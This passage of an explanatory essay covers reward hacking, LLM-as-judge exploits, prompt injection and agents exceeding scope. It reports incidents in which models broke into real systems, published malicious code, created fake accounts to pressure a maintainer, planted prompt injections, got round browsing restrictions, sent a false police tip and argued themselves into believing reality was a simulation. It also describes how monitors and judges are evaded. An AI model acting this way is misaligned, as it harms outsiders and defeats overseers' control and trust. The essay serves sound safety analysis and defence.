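Every reward marked a real success, so the detector's precision was 100%, and inspecting the training scores would not have revealed a problem. The fault was in the choice of training levels, much as a pneumonia classifier can learn to recognise a hospital if sick patients mostly come from one place. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels made the error much less common. But the researchers knew which two goals they wanted to separate, while someone training an agent for office work would first have to work out which goals it might confuse.

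Developers can therefore remedy reward hacking with better tests and goal misgeneralisation with more varied training tasks. A developer who sees an agent do the wrong thing may not know at first which problem it is. If the bad behaviour earned a high score, the scoring is at fault. If it would have earned a low score but never came up in training, the training tasks were too narrow.

### Telling a model what people want

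Older game-playing agents had no way to work out what their designers intended. Current language models can usually describe those intentions quite well, so perhaps developers should tell them to serve the intentions and focus less on designing a perfect score.

OpenAI has moved in this direction with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models must understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, one that optimises for immediate approval, and one "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the model thinks the user may have overlooked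 something, it should point this out and let the user decide.

Another rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. That would cover a break-in at an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised without the rule that they were going beyond their task, and o3 recognised that its plan went against the user's intention. These agents went ahead anyway, presumably because earlier training had rewarded passing the test.

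Clear instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short puzzles, and permission to stop greatly reduced it on the harder tasks. A statement of intent can also cover situations that no test anticipates. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully meet the new document and that it is looking for better ways to train them.

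A developer needs a way to detect success, both to train a model to follow intentions and to check whether it does. OpenAI has used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade responses against the Model Spec. It tested the grading criteria on sample responses that humans had labelled, and had people review the disagreements. This is a reasonable way to check whether the grader's judgments match people's on responses that people can judge. It gives less assurance about long agent tasks, where the grader may have access to a plausible account of the work but not to the work's effects.

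In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time on which of two answers was better, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. GPT-4 also tended to favour longer answers, and its choice could depend on the order in which it saw them. Such a bias may hardly matter in an ordinary comparison of two products, but a model trained on the judge's choices can learn to exploit it.

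*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged whether another model's answers matched the correct ones. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words of the kind that usually introduce a solution, which the judge often marked as correct. Several well-known models made the same mistake as judges. Training a judge on examples of such empty answers made it much more robust, at least against answers of that kind.

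Judges that look specifically for cheating have a mixed record as well. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. Consider again the hard task that 0.1% of attempts solve and 1% exploit, and suppose that a monitor never rejects a real solution:

| Exploits the monitor catches | Share of remaining passes that are real |
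|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 65% | 22% |
| 89% | 48% |
| 99% | 91% |

Even these figures hold only at the start of training. If training rewards every passing attempt that the monitor doesn't flag, the exploits it detects will become rarer and the others more common, so its detection rate will fall. METR warns about this, citing experiments in which models under strong training pressure learned to evade a monitor instead of giving up their exploits. It recommends using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and fixing them, rather than penalising the model whenever the monitor flags an attempt.

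A developer therefore needs evidence that was not used in training to check whether the agent did what was intended. Hidden tests can provide it for programs. For other work, experts can examine a random sample of the attempts that passed. If they examine 60 and find no exploits, the developer can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than about 5% of passes. Finding none in 300 would lower the limit to about 1%. These figures assume that the experts recognise every exploit in the sample, which METR says can take careful reading and close knowledge of the task.

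An audit also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one that does best in the audit, the developer is selecting for audit performance too, although choosing among 50 versions exerts far less pressure than millions of training attempts. The people who gave the agent its task can often judge more reliably whether it did what they wanted, but they may find out only when the program fails or a customer complains.

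## How AI agents recognise what they may act on

An AI agent must determine whose instructions to follow, which systems it may act on and whether its actions have real effects. It usually receives only text and screenshots, so it judges all three from visible signs.

| What the agent has to judge | Marks it can use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | Where a text appears in the input, and whether it is worded as an order | *Spoofing*: an attacker's text passes for the user's |
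| Which systems are in scope | A company or domain name, or the fact that a system responds | *Collateral match*: a stranger's system resembles the permitted one |
| Whether it is in a test | Invented names, odd dates, surroundings that look staged | *Collateral match*: a real person passes for part of the exercise |

An agent can also correctly recognise a test of its behaviour and act better during the test than it would elsewhere, so the evaluators miss the fault they were looking for.

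### Text that passes for an instruction

A language model reads its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Markers show which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and training teaches the model to obey the operator and user and to treat tool output as information. But this is a learned tendency that no software enforces. *Prompt injection* is a form of spoofing in which the decoy is an instruction that someone puts in a web page or email. The agent reads the instruction and obeys it as if the user had written it.

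Where a text appears in an agent's input is weak evidence of who wrote it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out that many applications paste outside content into the part of the input reserved for the user. An agent that trusts everything in that part will also trust an attacker's email pasted there.

When Anthropic began testing a browser agent in August 2025, it tried 123 prompt injections covering 29 attack scenarios. The injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. If each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

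Attackers can also adapt to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 defences against injections and related attacks. For most of these defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

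### A real company with the fictional target's name

An agent can follow the right person's instructions and still act on the wrong system. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret flag from a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. No prompt listed the systems in scope.

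In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A mistake about scope therefore explains a good part of its behaviour.

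An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped attacking once it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. But in replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

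In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now says the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to read it as a sign that the system was real.

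### Mistakes and workarounds on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, some of them on the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic grouped them by what Claude did. Sorting them by what Claude got wrong gives a different picture:

| What Claude did | Mistake or workaround |
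|---|---|
| Reached data that required a fee or an access token | Workaround, since Claude had met the restriction and found a way past it |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its browsing tool | Workaround, of a restriction on Claude itself |
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | Could be either, since an agent might take the server for part of an exercise |
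| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A mistake about what its instructions allowed, at least in the best-known case |

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Like any exclusion rule, such a list protects only against what its writers thought of.

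The police flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it, although they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. The workarounds still matter because the agent had already noticed the restriction, so a clearer label on the website would not have prevented them.

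### The attack on a software maintainer

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, best tests the mistaken-identity explanation. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

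UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to plant a prompt injection for other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

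AISI had set up the exercise's tasks incorrectly, leaving them without an apparent solution. It said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also faced impossible tasks.

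During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". In August, AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the agent attacked because it mistook real people for personas, correcting that mistake should have stopped the attack.

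Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in a simulation with no internet access. A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let Mythos 5 continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

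With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

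Mistaken identity therefore explains Mythos 5's behaviour poorly, although it fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. Telling Mythos 5 who the maintainer was made no measurable difference, while an explicit ban stopped most of the attacks. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise that the attack was out of scope, since it gave that answer when asked, but that judgement did not control its actions during the task.

Mythos 5 may have carried on because it correctly detected that the replay was simulated, but that would not explain why it also answered that a real person would come to harm. The size of this gap between a model's answers and its actions depends on the question. Several other models also attacked after saying that an attack would harm real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in just three models, including Mythos 5.

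*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe in its own assessment. The article describes the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty", which is a stronger charge than confusing a person with a character.

### Marks that show almost nothing

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons for thinking that AISI had staged the whole project. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid, including these:

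| Mark | What Mythos 5 inferred | Why the inference fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | The maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The exercise network had looked up GitHub and other common services | The maintainer was working from inside the exercise | The lookups had no particular link to this maintainer |
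| The project matched the exercise's theme | The designers had planted it | Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme |
| Every other route looked blocked | This route had to be the intended one | It assumes that attacking the project was part of the exercise |
| The clock showed 2026 | The dates were artificial | It was 2026 |

In detection theory terms, most of these marks have a likelihood ratio near 1. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable, whereas random errors would have pointed in both directions. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

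They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish. The evidence for that is indirect. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found examples of biased reasoning there, but they did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

This bias also weakens monitoring, because a second detector adds little if it takes its evidence from the first. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which review an agent's reasoning after the event, would have caught the earlier break-ins. They would have missed the PyPI attack because they classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning.

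### Agents that recognise a test

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. One of those six, GPT-5.5, never tried, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier.

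The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. In Anthropic's own experiments, extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, which gives the training explanation some support. Both explanations may be partly right, and AISI's simulated exercises cannot separate them.

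Believing that a situation is a test can make a model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 treated a supposed simulation as permission to attack. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, a model misbehaved less when it said that it was being tested than when it said that the situation was real. Making a test look more realistic may therefore increase misconduct in one model and reduce it in another.

Outside cybersecurity exercises, agents also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models seemed to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. At that rate, the agent might think its actions were harmless in about 7,600 of every million real sessions. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation.

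### Limits that do not rely on the agent's judgement

A network filter that lets an agent reach only listed systems works even if the agent doesn't understand the list. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Willison considers a list of permitted domains a much stronger protection against data theft than trusting addresses because of where they appear.

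But the list has to include whatever the job requires. Mythos 5 carried out its two most serious attacks through PyPI and GitHub, which programmers use every day. A filter that fully allowed both sites would have let both attacks through. An operator could allow downloads and block uploads, but then the agent couldn't contribute code to a project on its own. AISI is building finer network controls into its future tests. Anthropic has gone further and switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, although this makes those tests less like real use.

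Writing the list in the prompt is easier, but relies on the agent to apply it. Clear limits would still have helped, judging by how Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation and how Mythos 5 responded to an outright ban. But three attacks in 25 after such a ban are far too many for an agent with access to other people's systems.

Software outside the model can also enforce permissions on particular actions. Willison (2026) describes an example from Claude's chat service, where the model can see private details from past conversations and also open web pages. An attacker's page could include instructions to send those details to the attacker by visiting a web address that contains them. Anthropic therefore let the browsing tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This rule blocks the obvious attack even if the model is completely fooled.

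A developer named Ayush Paul then found a loophole. The tool could also open links inside pages, which made browsing more useful but let whoever wrote a page supply permitted addresses. Exceptions like this weaken a rule enforced outside the model, but developers can inspect and close them.

Some outside controls are detectors themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In Anthropic's tests on its three main incidents, the cyber safeguards for its general-release model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filter for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. These safeguards were off during the exercises so that evaluators could measure what the models could do.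 Security professionals face the same problem, because a filter that stops attacks will also stop some legitimate testing.

*Authenticated instructions* are meant to deal with prompt injection more directly. The user's software could sign each request with a cryptographic key, and a separate program could refuse any important action that did not follow from a signed request. As with signed email, the signature would confirm only who sent the request, and a user might sign one with an attacker's text pasted into it. The check also would not stop the model from reading unsigned text and being influenced by it.

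*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a related system that separates the user's request from everything else the agent reads. One model sees only the request and writes a program of steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each action. A hostile email cannot add a step, though it can still supply a false fact. The system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It is better suited to tasks the agent can plan in advance than to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

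The last option is for the agent to ask a person before any act that is hard to undo, such as sending a form, publishing code or deleting records. Anthropic's browser agent asks before it buys or publishes something or shares personal data. Asking before every form submission would probably have stopped the false police tip, since anyone reading the tip could have seen that the agent had witnessed nothing.

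Having a person confirm an agent's actions takes up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone would have had to be on call or the agents would have had to wait. Rushed approvals would save time but catch fewer mistakes.

The person approving an action also needs to see the action itself, not just the agent's description of it. If Mythos 5 had asked for permission to contact "a persona in the exercise", a busy supervisor might well have agreed. A request that showed the real GitHub address, the code and the newly created accounts would have been much harder to approve by mistake.
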